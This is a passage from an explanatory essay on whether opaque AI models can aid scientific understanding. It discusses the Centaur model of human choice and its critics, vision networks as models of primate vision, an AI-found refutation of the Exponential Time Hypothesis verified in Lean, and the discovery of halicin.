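Centaur beat the standard models in all but one of the experiments in this comparison. It also did well when the team changed the story around a task, added a third option, or tested it on logical reasoning, which was not in its new training data. Size did help, since a smaller version built on an 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on familiar experiments but less well on new ones.

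The comparison favoured Centaur in that it could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions to that person's habits, while the team fitted each standard model with a single set of parameters for everyone. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from capturing individual differences, which psychologists can also model by fitting each person separately.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer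 approvals because a better expert had approved it.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. Counting approvals gives each expert a weight of 1, while trusting the best expert gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst. Suppose only the best expert approves product A and only the two weakest approve product B. Counting favours B by 2 to 1, and trusting the best expert favours A by 1 to 0.375. An equal mixture gives B 1.19 and A 1, so it predicts a much closer choice than either strategy alone.

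The researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The first formula scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised formula 71.7. On this task, the simple revised formula matched Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, and it was found without looking inside Centaur. However, the researchers seem to have revised the formula using the same choices they then scored it on. An experiment with new participants would be a stronger test.

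### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Critics have questioned whether Centaur is a model of thinking at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of its advantage over standard models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, people often repeat their last choice, whatever the task is. Centaur still beat the standard models when the researchers removed the task, but in other tests it did worse than those models when the researchers removed people's earlier choices.

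Ding and Liu found something similar in four tasks. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the standard models did when they deleted the instructions, and when they also deleted the description of what happened during the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* quotes an outside researcher, Burr, who thinks the result shifts the burden of proof without refuting the whole approach. Burr points out that Centaur still does best with the full description and that four tasks are a small sample. Ding and Liu also didn't address Centaur's success in new experiments.

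Other critics tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues value the collection of experiments but doubt that we can learn much about the mind from the model. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Musslick and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. They found that it predicts the next choice well but behaves differently from people when it produces a series of choices. Binz and colleagues had found that such simulations matched human behavior well in three experiments, so whether Centaur can stand in for people seems to depend on the task.

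Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects more generally that predicting what people do doesn't explain how they do it. He therefore describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He also notes that Centaur's team called it the first true unified model of human cognition in 2024 and toned down the claim for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mental mechanisms.

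These criticisms also affect the use of Centaur as a guide to better theories. If Centaur predicts a choice from someone's habits, a psychologist who tries to explain that choice through the task will be looking for the wrong explanation. The revised formula for expert ratings avoids this problem because it refers only to the ratings, and anyone can test it. Finding out why Centaur made a surprising prediction would be harder. Binz and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders for this, but hadn't yet done so.

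The two papers don't compare tiny networks with Centaur directly. Ji-An and colleagues learned more about the mechanisms behind particular choices, but they warn that their method may not extend easily to more complicated tasks. Centaur covers far more kinds of experiment.

### Whether better vision models resemble the brain more

Neuroscientists have another reason to care about what happens inside a network, since they use image classifiers as models of the visual system. For years, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains.

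Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that more accurate networks are no longer better models of primate vision. They used three tests of how closely networks match the vision of people and other primates, and found that the match has levelled off, and in some cases got worse, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. They suspect that the newest networks recognise objects by strategies that primates don't use.

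Abdülkadir Gökçe and Martin Schrimpf found a more mixed pattern in 2024 when they trained more than 600 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. As the models grew, they kept getting better at matching people's behaviour, but their match with neurons levelled off. Both studies suggest that a neuroscientist gains little from enlarging a network just to predict neurons better.

Training also seems to matter. In an earlier study, Serre's group trained networks to attend to the parts of images that people find important, which made the networks' strategies more human-like without reducing their accuracy. Extra training on human choices made Centaur's activations better predictors of people's brain activity. Linsley and colleagues therefore recommend that vision scientists design and train networks around biology instead of waiting for technology companies to produce better models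 of the brain by accident.

### A readable proof from an unreadable model

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all the possibilities takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis said that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

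In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a smaller factor, about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually falls towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. It falls extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it reaches one half only when n is 2^256, which is a number with 78 digits. The result therefore doesn't provide a faster way to solve practical problems, but it removes an assumption on which many other hardness results had relied.

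Both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. They only have to confirm that the formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof, matches the intended theorem.

People can check a proof without fully understanding it. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". So for a short time, computer scientists could be sure of the theorem even though no one may have been able to explain all of it.

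By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler follow-up proof, with a somewhat slower algorithm. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. In November, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that a simpler refutation now existed.

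None of these people had to interpret the models' weights. A proof contains every reason for believing its conclusion, so readers could look for the main idea, cut what wasn't needed and write a better version. They may never know how the models came up with the idea. This could matter to someone who wants to find similar ideas, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true or how well people can understand the proof.

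### Readable outputs in empirical science

The refutation is a strong counterexample to the claim that a model nobody understands can't contribute to understanding. The same result is harder to get outside mathematics because, as King points out, mathematicians establish claims by proof and scientists need experiments. Lean could confirm that Newton's laws imply elliptical orbits, but not that real planets obey those laws.

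Scientists can still check many outputs of an opaque model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) mentions drug discovery as an area where unreliable explanations may be acceptable, because experiments test the resulting hypotheses. This follows the distinction between finding an idea and justifying it. But a successful experiment may confirm an output without explaining it.

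In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues identified halicin as an antibiotic using a network trained on 2,335 molecules that they had tested for their effect on bacteria. They used the network to rank about 6,000 other compounds, tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory and found that 51 slowed bacterial growth. Halicin stood out because it was unlike existing antibiotics, and it cured infections in mice.

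Chemists can draw halicin's structure, but the drawing doesn't explain why it kills bacteria the way a proof explains why a theorem is true. The team needed further experiments to find out that halicin disrupts the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane, which the cell uses as a source of energy. They learned this without interpreting the network, so its opacity didn't prevent them from understanding the drug.

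Equations and explicit models, such as the formula for dark matter and the revised rule for expert ratings, are closer to proofs because a reader can follow them, simplify them and work out what they predict. Unlike a proof, however, neither contains the evidence that it is true. Cosmologists would have to compare the formula with real observations as well as simulations, and psychologists would have to test the rule on new people. These tests take much longer than running a proof checker, and even a successful one covers only the conditions that someone thought to try.
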